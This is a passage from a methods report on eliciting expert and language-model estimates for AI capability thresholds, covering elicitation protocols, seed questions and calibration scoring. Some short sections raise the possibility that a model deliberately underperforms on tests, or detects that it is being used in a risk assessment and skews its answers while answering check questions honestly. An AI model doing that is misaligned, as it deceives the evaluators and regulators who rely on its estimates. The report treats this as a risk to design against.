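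Their networks so far are only illustrations, and they found no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. After a workshop with 22 experts, researchers from both camps later compared the approaches in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). They found no consensus on the state of the art, although the EU's Code expects companies to use it.

### Narrow questions or broad ones

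Both approaches break a large question into small ones, and it is not obvious that this improves the answer. Small questions are easier to think about and to match to tests. They also show where the risk comes from, so a defender can see which step to block. But an expert who answers the large question directly can draw on experience of how attacks turn out, including attacks by routes the analysts left out. Experts who answer small questions may each imagine a different route, and the product of their answers may not describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than a direct estimate.

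Critics have put a stronger objection to SaferAI's researchers, arguing that experts should see everything known about a model and estimate the yearly damage directly. They think the hard part is predicting how the world will react. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will join in, and if losses mount, firms and governments will improve their defences. Experts can allow for this when they estimate the total, but a rigid formula leaves it out. The critics also doubt that easier agreement on narrow questions is a good sign. If experts agree on every input but still disagree about the total, they argue, the experts must disagree with the organisers' formula, which then hides their uncertainty.

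SaferAI's researchers reply that experts told them narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that studies from the 1980s and 1990s supported breaking questions down. They also find that experts interpret even narrow questions differently, so experts answering a broad one might each assume a different scenario. However, they accept that the older studies may not apply here and that they have not compared the two approaches.

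The critics seem right about the total, and SaferAI seems right that the parts are useful. An organiser can ask experts to estimate the total first, then the factors, and then to explain any large difference between their own total and the one the model calculates from their answers. This adds one question per capability level.

### Errors that multiply and factors that move together

When analysts multiply factors, they also multiply the errors. If they overestimate each of four factors by 50 percent, the product is about five times the true value. Independent errors do less damage because some of them cancel. Suppose the 90 percent range for each factor runs from half the best guess to double it, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the range for the product runs from a quarter of the best guess to four times it. If all four errors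 move together, the range runs from a sixteenth of the best guess to sixteen times it.

Factors are often correlated. Suppose an attack has five steps and 60 percent of groups would succeed at each. If the steps are independent, only 8 percent of groups complete the attack. If the same skilled groups succeed at every step, 60 percent do. SaferAI handles this by asking for the probability of success at each step, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one.

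It does not model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, AI helps a lot, and 100 attackers each have a 20 percent chance of success. In the other, 20 attackers each have a 2 percent chance. The average number of successes is 10.2. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying gives 60 attackers with an 11 percent chance, or 6.6 successes, about a third too low.

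Other links between factors can make the estimate too high. SaferAI's scenarios, for example, hold defences constant, so they may overstate the damage if defenders react quickly. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the test result will be too low. Analysts can link factors with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

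### A checklist for one question

The participants in SaferAI's pilot had to ask about several of these points themselves. A well-posed question about AI risk should meet all of them:

- It asks for one quantity in a unit that somebody could count, such as dollars or a share of attempts.
- It sets a period and says how long the attackers have.
- It describes the attackers' number, skill and experience with AI.
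- It describes the target's defences and says whether they improve.
- It lists the tools that the attackers have without the model.
- It defines the model's ability by a test result, including how reliably the model must succeed.
- It says whether the attackers have got past the model's safeguards.
- It says which earlier steps have already succeeded.
- It leaves out value-laden words such as "significant".
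- Someone who knew exactly what had happened could answer it without asking what it meant.

One of Microsoft's cyber thresholds refers to "meaningful uplift to a low- to medium-skilled actor's ability" to carry out highly disruptive attacks. An organiser who simply asked experts whether a model provides this would fail most of the list. A better question, about one kind of attack, would be:

> Consider groups of up to five people, none of whom has worked in computer security or used AI for more than everyday tasks. Each group spends three months in 2027 trying to extort money from one company with 50 to 250 employees, which uses standard commercial security software and does not change its defences during that time. The group starts with no access to the company's systems. It has a search engine and unrestricted use of an AI model that solves benchmark task T in more than nine of ten attempts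 but fails at most harder tasks. Out of 1,000 such groups, how many would receive a payment within the three months? Give the numbers that you think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.

The experts would then answer the same question for groups with a search engine but no generative AI. If their middle values were 12 groups in 1,000 with AI and 5 in 1,000 without it, the uplift would be about 0.7 percentage points. Separate questions would cover how many groups would try and how much damage each success would do. The company or a regulator would still have to decide whether 0.7 points is "meaningful."

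## Choosing the experts and running the elicitation

To estimate how many groups of novices could extort money from a small company, a panel needs people who understand such attacks, people who have defended small companies, and someone who has studied criminals. SaferAI's two pilot panels disagreed mainly about how skilled criminal groups are, which an investigator is better placed to judge than a programmer. Someone on the panel also has to know how well current AI models work outside of tests.

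Few people understand both the threat and AI. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought only people with both kinds of knowledge could give meaningful estimates. Knowledge of AI should spread as more specialists use it at work. Until then, an organiser can give each threat specialist time to use a model before the session and invite AI researchers to answer questions.

Recruiting is slow too. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD asked computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer questions from a school science test. The team wrote to 170 experts; 44 replied and 18 completed the survey. More than half of those offered 800 euros alone finished it, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report alone. Computer scientists in industry often felt uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy.

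In the OECD's studies, experts often agreed once they talked, but their numerical ratings still varied a lot, partly because nobody can follow every branch of AI research. The team began to rely more on benchmark results. Testers can often measure what a model can do, so a panel should spend its time on what testers can't measure, such as how many criminals would use the model.

The OECD's work suggested that a small group gives similar overall results to a large one. One reason is that experts read the same papers, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose all experts make equally large errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two experts' errors. The average of five experts then has a typical error 77 percent as large as one expert's, compared with 74 percent for ten experts and 71 percent for a hundred. If the errors were independent, the figure for ten experts would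 be 32 percent. An organiser therefore gains more by adding someone from a different background than by adding another member of the same laboratory. About ten people is a reasonable size, since a panel of ten can lose a few members, as SaferAI's pilot did, without shrinking to two or three.

### Staff of the company being judged

A company's employees know the most about its unreleased model, but they also have a stake in the answer, which can bias them even when they are trying to be honest. Seed questions won't reveal this bias, because an employee may be well calibrated on neutral questions about past cyberattacks and still lean towards the answer that lets the company release its model.

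Some protocols ask experts to declare vested interests at the start, which helps the facilitator look out for bias but doesn't remove it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes an elicitation in which two of the three experts predicting a medical trial's results had helped write its grant application.

It would be better for employees to brief the panel, answer its questions about the model, and leave before it gives any estimates. The company could also collect its employees' estimates and publish them next to the panel's without pooling the two. If employees put the chance of an attack at 1 percent and outsiders put it at 8 percent, readers should see both numbers. Someone other than the company should choose the outsiders, because the company could pick people who already agree with it.

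### Subject experts or trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. They regularly give probabilities and then find out how often they were right, which subject experts rarely do. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought such generalists could compete with specialists on certain questions, but there were doubts about whether their skill would carry over to new and highly technical ones. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

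The choice between superforecasters and subject experts can change the answer a lot. Hadshar describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated catastrophic risks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the two groups' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by about a factor of ten.

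An organiser can recruit both subject experts and generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI models had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Such estimates are useful for setting thresholds because they link specific abilities to a probability of harm.

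Forecasters are probably most useful for estimating quantities with some historical data, such as the number of criminal groups active next year. Specialists should be better at judging whether a novice could complete a particular step. The organiser can check this by having both groups answer the same seed questions.

### Four ways to run a panel

Groups of experts make predictable mistakes. They anchor, keeping their estimates too close to the first number they hear, and they give ranges that are too narrow. In meetings, a senior or talkative member can sway the others' estimates. The main protocols differ in when experts can influence each other.

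| Protocol | First answers | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Each expert answers seed and target questions alone | None needed | Analysts pool the answers with performance weights |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Each expert answers seed and target questions alone | A facilitated discussion of the questions and first answers | Each expert revises alone and analysts pool the results |
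| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Each expert gives a distribution alone | A facilitated discussion of all the distributions | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Delphi | Each expert answers an anonymous survey | A facilitator circulates a summary | Each expert revises over one or more further rounds and analysts average the results |

Cooke's classical model uses seed questions to expose overconfidence. An analyst usually interviews the experts separately, so no one can dominate and the experts never have to agree. But if two experts understand a question differently, they may never find out.

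IDEA adds a discussion to fix this. For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then her best guess, and finally her confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between the two limits. Giving the limits first keeps her from anchoring on her best guess. Because she states her confidence last, she can choose a range that feels natural instead of having to imagine exactly what a 90 percent range looks like.

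Analysts then stretch or shrink the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 12 successes and she is 60 percent confident that the number is between 8 and 20. To get a 90 percent range, the analysts multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives 6 to 24. In a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that the four-part question produced less overconfident ranges than a question that fixed the confidence level.

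In IDEA, the discussion is mainly for clarifying the question, and the experts give their final answers privately. SaferAI's pilot also had experts estimate, discuss and revise, but it did not use seed questions to determine whose revisions deserved more weight.

In SHELF, the facilitator also asks the experts to agree on one distribution. The facilitator first trains them on a practice problem and asks about their expertise, evidence and interests. Each expert then gives a minimum and maximum, followed by a median and quartiles. This order is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the group discusses the curves. Since the experts may never share a single opinion, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets them settle on one distribution without anyone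 conceding, but a forceful member can still shape it, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

Delphi keeps experts anonymous to protect them from dominant voices. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies and lost in two, but many of the experiments used students instead of specialists. Anonymity also doesn't remove the pressure to join the majority, because each expert still sees where the group stands. The rounds take time, too. In the OECD's modified version, experts met online after the survey and often explained how they would change their ratings, but none of them went back to the survey to change them.

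### Testing SHELF against the classical model

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model and equal weights. Three specialists in motor neurone disease individually answered ten seed questions. They then met, saw the anonymised answers and agreed on a distribution for each question. To test the classical model fairly, Williams and colleagues calculated the experts' weights for each question from their answers to the other nine.

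All three ways of combining the answers did better than the individual experts on most measures. The classical model's middle values were closest to the truth, with an average squared error of 14.7, against 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. SHELF did best on two scores that judge the whole distribution. On the logarithmic score, which rewards putting high probability near the truth, SHELF scored 34.9, the classical model 36.3 and equal weights 37.3 (lower is better).

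With three people and ten questions, these gaps could easily be due to chance. SHELF also had an advantage because its answers came from a second attempt, after the experts had seen each other's first answers. IDEA would have had the same advantage. The group's distributions were narrower than the others, perhaps because the experts had learned from each other or become overconfident together.

One expert's answers show why discussion matters. On the four questions that asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage, this expert differed greatly from the other two. The classical model therefore gave the expert no weight and weighted the other two almost equally. Without those four questions, the same expert would have received the largest weight, 45 percent. The three experts' views on these questions moved closer together in the meeting, so the expert may have had trouble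 with the scale rather than poor judgement about the disease.

For capability thresholds, IDEA looks like the best starting point. Experts from different fields will misread each other's questions, so they need to discuss them. But nobody should press them to agree, because a regulator needs to know if half of the panel thinks a model is dangerous. Nobody has yet compared these protocols on questions about AI risk.

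### Panels of language models

A human Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and a company may release another model in that time. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested a much faster alternative in *Scalable Delphi*. They gave five copies of a language model different personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked each for an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarised the answers anonymously, and the five then revised their estimates.

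The true answers to the target questions are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on known benchmark scores. They used three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) find or exploit security flaws. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel to estimate it in a single round from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. For four of the five models they tried, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The fifth, Llama-4 Maverick, reached 0.94 on one benchmark but only 0.86 and 0.74 on the others.

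The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two benchmarks and fell to 0.30 on the third, so the estimates depended on information about particular agents. Memorised scores don't seem to explain the results, because both models did much worse when asked to recall scores on one of the benchmarks without any context.

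But this was a fairly easy kind of question. A model given the scores of one agent (60 percent) and a weaker related agent (38 percent) can place a third agent between them. No such list of similar cases exists for estimating the chance that novices extort money from a company.

The panels were also much worse at expressing uncertainty. The copies' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as confidence intervals, but the classical model requires ranges with a stated probability, so accurate best guesses aren't enough.

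They then reran SaferAI's two human studies. In the pilot on malicious software, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 percentage points on average, less than a third of the gap between the two human panels. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed by 12.8 points and were generally higher than those of the first panel, which was already the more worried of the two. GPT-5.1's agreement with the first panel doesn't show that the panel was right.

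In the ransomware study, the models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their quantity estimates sometimes were not. The scenario had 10 criminal groups without AI. With the most capable AI, the human experts' median estimate was 30 groups, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175.

The rerun also showed that one question was ambiguous. The briefing listed an average ransom of $550,000 and a 30 percent chance that a victim pays. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks. Four of the five copies of each model started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every copy started within 6 percent of $550,000.

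Under the old wording, one copy of Claude Opus 4.1 read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After seeing the others' much lower estimates, it cut its answer to $275,000. Human panels can make the same mistake, which is a good reason to keep the first-round answers.

The personas provided little of the variety that a real panel has, so five personas on one model are closer to one expert than to five. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary.

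Lorenz and Fritz also used two AI models to rerun a 2019 study in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half of the human panel's 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. When the researchers added observations made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28 percent. An organiser can therefore easily update a panel of models, but the new figures aren't necessarily better. The original study may also have been in the models' training data.

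### Agreement without independence

Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The middle 90 percent of AI researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0 to 70 percent. The models probably agree because their training data overlaps, since 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or the like. An analyst who treated the models as 241 independent experts would be far too confident in the result.

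Seed questions help somewhat when models differ in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tried Cooke-style weights on two multiple-choice tests, using a fifth of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. On the harder test, weighting raised the accuracy of a panel of three similar models from 86.0 to 88.0 percent, and that of a panel of seven mixed models from 83.8 to 87.8 percent. The best single model in the mixed panel scored 88.0 percent, so weighting mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. Weighting also led to fewer confident mistakes than the best model made alone.

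The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a panel of AI models that started in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with short reasons. The institute picks models by general capability and takes the median of their answers, without weighting them by performance.

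The first results appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The models' median forecast of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by 2050. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The institute had asked human panels a similar question for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the experts gave 2 percent for 2050.

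AIRO also examines how the risk would change if AI capabilities grew faster than expected. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then estimates the risk assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. That assumption raised the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. These estimates link capability to risk, as a capability threshold must, but the index measures general ability and provides little information about any one weapon or type of attack.

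There is some evidence that models forecast well on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by a margin too small to be statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs did far worse than the best ten, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if many of them are weak. But no one can yet score a forecast about 2050, whether a person or a model made it.

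### Models judging models

All four of AIRO's first models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products are among those that could cause the harm. Jackson and colleagues raise the general objection that such forecasts are circular, because the systems estimating the risk are built like those being assessed. A capable model might also detect that it is being used in a risk assessment and skew its answers.

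Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out using models, since human experts are scarce and expensive. They call for testing, the use of several methods side by side, and human oversight. An organiser could also exclude the model under assessment and use models from other developers. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but the models would still share much of their training data and therefore many of their errors.

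Another reply is that models are easier to examine than people. An organiser can remove a piece of evidence, reword a question and run the panel again, as Lorenz and Fritz did. Good scores on seed questions are less reassuring. They can show that a model is competent, but a model, like a company's employee, could answer the seed questions honestly and deliberately skew its other answers.

Even accurate models might not persuade policymakers, who may trust human experts more. For now, panels of models are most useful for testing the questions before the human experts meet. Rerunning SaferAI's pilot with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, so an organiser can afford to run several developers' models, look for questions that they interpret differently, and fix the wording.

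## Writing the seed questions

Seed questions determine how much weight each expert gets, so an organiser has to write them as carefully as the target questions. The experts must not be able to look up the answers, but they need enough background to give a sensible range. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, suggest taking answers from forthcoming reports, unpublished data, or unusual subgroups of existing data. An epidemiologist may remember how many Germans caught salmonella last year, but probably not how many of them were women over 70 in Saxony.

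Finding seed questions requires someone who knows the field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise organisers to consult a couple of specialists, who then can't sit on the panel. Excluding them is a real drawback in AI risk, which has few specialists.

### Same field or neighbouring field

Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions come from the same field as the targets and have answers that will appear soon after the elicitation. Suppose a panel meets in November 2019 to forecast what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the World Health Organization will publish the share for 2015 to 2018 in December, the organiser can use that as a seed question.

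Colson and Cooke describe an elicitation that Rothlisberger and colleagues published in 2012. Nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species had done after arriving in the Great Lakes by ship. The 13 seed questions covered 2006 figures such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed, the number of days people spent fishing for sport, and the money they spent on it. Government agencies released the answers in annual reports after the experts had given their estimates.

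Some of the 41 target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, so the seed questions matched them closely. Others were about what the quantities would have been if the species had never arrived. No seed question can test experts on these directly, because nobody will observe the answers. Uplift questions have the same weakness when they are about what attackers would have achieved without a model, unless researchers can run a safe experiment with and without it.

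If nobody knows the answers to the seed questions yet, the organiser also can't favour an expert, even by accident, by picking questions that suit them. But the organiser has to wait for the answers before weighting the experts, and a company that wants to release a model next month may not be willing to wait.

The alternative is to ask about past facts that the experts are unlikely to know. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, the answers come from confidential reports on salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces. Hanea and Nane would class these seed questions as coming from the same field if the target questions are about the same provinces, and from a neighbouring field if the targets are about the whole European Union.

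Sometimes the only data available for seed questions come from a neighbouring field. One elicitation concerned a parasite that had only recently infected a species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the newly infected species.

Seed questions about past facts from a neighbouring field can still be good, though Hanea and Nane call them a last resort. Bamber and Aspinall (2013) surveyed specialists about the future of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues give an example of that survey's seed questions in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*. It asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre. The balance is roughly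 the snow they gained minus the ice and snow they lost to melting. A glaciologist can estimate it from snowfall and summer temperatures, but few would remember the figure.

A measurement from the same field can be a weaker test if the experts already know roughly what it will be. Bamber and colleagues told their panels to assume that ice sheets had raised sea level by 0.76 millimetres a year between 2000 and 2010. After the workshops, other researchers published a figure of 0.79. The organisers could have used this rate as a seed question, but most of the experts probably knew the earlier estimates, so it would have tested their memory more than their judgement.

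### The same form and scale

Hanea and Nane want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the links between quantities. A risk model may need both kinds of estimate, for example when attackers become more numerous and more successful at the same time. Seed questions about single quantities would not show which experts are good at judging that link.

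The scale matters too. If the targets use percentages, seed questions on another scale can lower an expert's score because of a difficulty that won't affect their answers to the targets, as may have happened to the motor neurone disease expert in the previous section.

Small counts cause a different problem. Hanea and Nane imagine asking how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. An expert whose median is one reef can only give zero as her 5 percent quantile, which implies a 5 percent chance of a negative number of reefs. The extortion question in the earlier checklist, about 1,000 groups of novices, would cause the same problem for an expert who expects only one group to succeed. The organiser could ask about 100,000 groups instead, as long as the seed questions use that scale too.

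Experts can misunderstand the target questions even when the seed questions match them in form. Bamber and colleagues asked how much more ice would flow into the sea. Some of Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, where it already displaces water, so only part of it raises the sea when it flows away. Eighteen of the 22 experts counted only that part, but four counted all of it. One of the four had a high score on the seed questions and a large weight, and the researchers had to correct that expert's answers afterwards using an ice-sheet model. A seed question about the same quantity might have exposed the misunderstanding earlier.

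### How many questions

Cooke originally recommended 8 to 10 seed questions, regardless of the number of target questions. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke collected, panels answered between 7 and 17 seed questions, and most answered 10.

Ten seed questions provide only modest evidence of an expert's calibration. Suppose the organiser flags anyone whose 90 percent ranges miss the true value so often that a well-calibrated expert would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing as badly. If an overconfident expert's ranges contain the true value only 70 percent of the time, the organiser would flag that expert 16 percent of the time with five questions, 35 percent with ten and 76 percent with twenty.

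Ten questions also make the scores coarse. In the long run, 5 percent of the true values should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest quantile, but 5 percent of ten questions is half a question. According to Hanea and Nane, the best possible score for statistical accuracy is therefore 0.83 with ten questions, and a perfect score of 1 takes at least 20. (The next section explains the formula.)

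Hanea and Nane illustrate this with two imaginary experts who give identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four of their middle values. One expert's four middle values are exactly right, but the method counts a true value equal to the middle value as falling below it, so this expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. Both are well calibrated, and the difference between their scores is meaningless. A score below 0.05 is much better evidence of a problem than a difference like this one.

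Bamber and colleagues checked how much a single question can matter by removing each of their 16 seed questions in turn, recalculating the weights and scoring the new pool. With all 16 questions, their pooled distribution had a statistical accuracy of 0.63. For half of the questions, removal cut the score to 0.39 or lower, and the lowest result was 0.29. All of these are still good scores, and the pooled distribution moved much less than the experts differed from each other, so the researchers reasonably concluded that no single question drove their result. But the example shows that two panels with scores of 0.3 and 0.6 may be equally good.

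*Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis (De Nooy, 2025), repeated this exercise for 49 studies with 7 to 21 seed questions each. The pool's score was steadier in studies with 17 or more seed questions when the weights could vary from question to question, but there was no clear trend when each expert had one fixed weight. Some of the steadiness is automatic, because each question is a smaller part of a larger set. The number of experts seemed to matter more than the number of questions.

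Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions if there are no more than 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. They base this on experience and have no studies of fatigue to support it. SaferAI's ransomware study, with 50 estimates per expert in each round, would be too long for this advice to apply.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) suggested in *The effect of the number of seed variables* that there may also be a maximum number of seed questions that ensures good performance. They used cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the others. One possible reason for a limit is that experts get tired. Another is that an organiser who needs many questions on one subject will often ask nearly the same thing several times.

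### Questions that share a cause

Suppose an organiser asks for next year's wheat yield in ten neighbouring counties whose yields are perfectly correlated. A well-calibrated expert gives ten 90 percent ranges. All ten contain the true value in nine years out of ten, and all ten miss in the other year, when there is a drought. The classical model would treat the ten misses as independent and give them a combined probability of one in ten billion, although the true probability was one in ten.

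Real seed questions are rarely this closely linked, but organisers often ask for the same quantity in several places or years. In one elicitation about political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region, so a global rise in terrorism would have surprised the experts on all eight.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Yuri Calleo, October 2026) measures how much links between seed questions distort calibration scores. Calleo simulated calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05, which should be about 5 percent of them. With fairly strong links between neighbouring questions, 10 percent scored below 0.05 when they answered 10 questions, and 62 percent did when they answered 100. Adding more linked questions therefore made calibrated experts look worse.

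In his correction, the analyst first labels each seed question by type of quantity, region and period. The analyst then finds the quantile of each expert's distribution at which each true value fell, such as the 80 percent quantile. If two questions share a cause, an expert's quantiles for them tend to be both high or both low.

Calleo assumes that the correlation between two positions is *ν* × exp(−*h*/*φ*), where *h* is the number of labels on which the questions differ, *ν* is the strength of the links for that expert, and *φ* sets how slowly the correlation fades as *h* grows. He estimates *ν* and *φ* from the order of an expert's positions rather than their values, to avoid mistaking a constant bias for a link between the questions.

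A computer then simulates thousands of perfectly calibrated experts who answer questions with these correlations. The corrected score is roughly the share of simulated experts whose results look at least as bad as the real expert's. Calleo also calculates how many independent questions would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

One of Calleo's cases is an elicitation with six experts and 20 seed questions about oil and economic growth. Nine asked for the growth of a leading economy, the OECD countries and the world in each of three periods. Calleo estimated a *ν* of 0.98 and a *φ* of 1, which gives a correlation of about 0.36 between questions that differed on one label and 0.13 between those that differed on two. The 20 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. Adjusting for this raised the best expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107, or from clearly suspect to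 acceptable.

The size of the correction depends on assumptions. When Calleo changed how far the correlation could reach, or used only the region label, the same expert's score varied from 0.057 to 0.212. In another panel, on terrorism and conflict, one expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 but stayed below 0.05 under some other assumptions. In the political violence panel, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001, and the correction did not change the verdict that the panel was poorly calibrated.

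If the true values are higher than every expert expected, the cause may be one unlucky surprise or a bias that the whole panel shares. No formula can separate the two using the answers to a single set of questions, but historical records of the same quantities could help.

Correcting the scores also doesn't necessarily improve the final estimate. In Calleo's simulations, weights from the corrected scores did about as well on new questions as the classical weights, or slightly worse. The classical score penalizes every expert too much, but it penalizes badly calibrated experts the most. The correction is mainly useful for interpreting a score.

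It is better to avoid linked questions in the first place. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. An organiser may learn more from 15 questions spread over different quantities, places and years than from 50 about the same thing. Recording the labels takes little effort and lets others check for links later.

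### Common faults

Colson and Cooke warn against using almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, as seed questions. Experts answer these no better than other people do, and their results don't predict how well they estimate quantities in their own field. An organiser can catch such questions by giving the draft to a few educated outsiders. If the outsiders do as well as the specialists, the questions don't test expertise.

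**Questions that favour one discipline.** If most of the seed questions for a panel on extortion are about malware, the programmers will probably score well and the criminologists badly, even when the risk depends mostly on how criminals behave. A sign of this fault is that the scores split the panel by profession. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of questions from each discipline or, if there is enough money, separate panels with their own seed questions. The organiser can also score everyone separately on each discipline's questions, but with about five questions per discipline these scores will be very rough.

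**Answers that leak.** Experts may find an answer in the organiser's reading material or look it up during a remote session. A sign of this is a very narrow range around the true value on a few questions, with much wider ranges on similar ones. Real knowledge can produce the same pattern, so the organiser should ask how the expert arrived at the answer. In remote elicitations, Hanea and Nane want experts to answer questions about past facts live with the facilitator, then finish the target questions later in their own time. For a panel of language models, the answers should have appeared only after the models' training ended, and the models should have no web access.

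**Questions chosen after the responses.** An organiser who has seen the answers can easily find a reason to drop a question. Suppose an expert's 90 percent ranges miss 6 of 20 true values. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 90 tests. If the organiser drops four of the missed questions as badly worded, the expert has missed 2 of 16, which is about what one would expect from good calibration. Readers can spot this only if they know the original list. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions, and the organiser could also give the list to an outsider before the session. A trial run with one or two specialists should find most of the questions that really are badly worded, before there are any scores that someone might want to improve.

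## Scoring experts and weighting their answers

Once the analysts have the experts' answers and the true values of the seed questions, they use the classical model to calculate two scores for each expert, then multiply the scores to get the expert's weight. Suppose experts A, B and C have each given 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for the same ten seed questions.

### Statistical accuracy

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible values of a quantity into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value falls in these bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analysts count how many of the ten true values fell in each bin.

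| Expert | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

B's 90 percent ranges missed six of the ten true values, which suggests strong overconfidence. To put a number on this, the analysts compare the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p* using the relative entropy:

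*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to *I*, which is zero only if the shares match exactly. *I* is 0.044 for A, 0.178 for C and 0.751 for B.

The formula comes from comparing two explanations of an expert's results. One is that the bins have the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The other is that their probabilities equal the observed shares, which fits the results best. With *N* seed questions, the results are e<sup>*N* × *I*</sup> times as likely under the second explanation as under the first. This ratio is 1.6 for A, 5.9 for C and about 1,800 for B.

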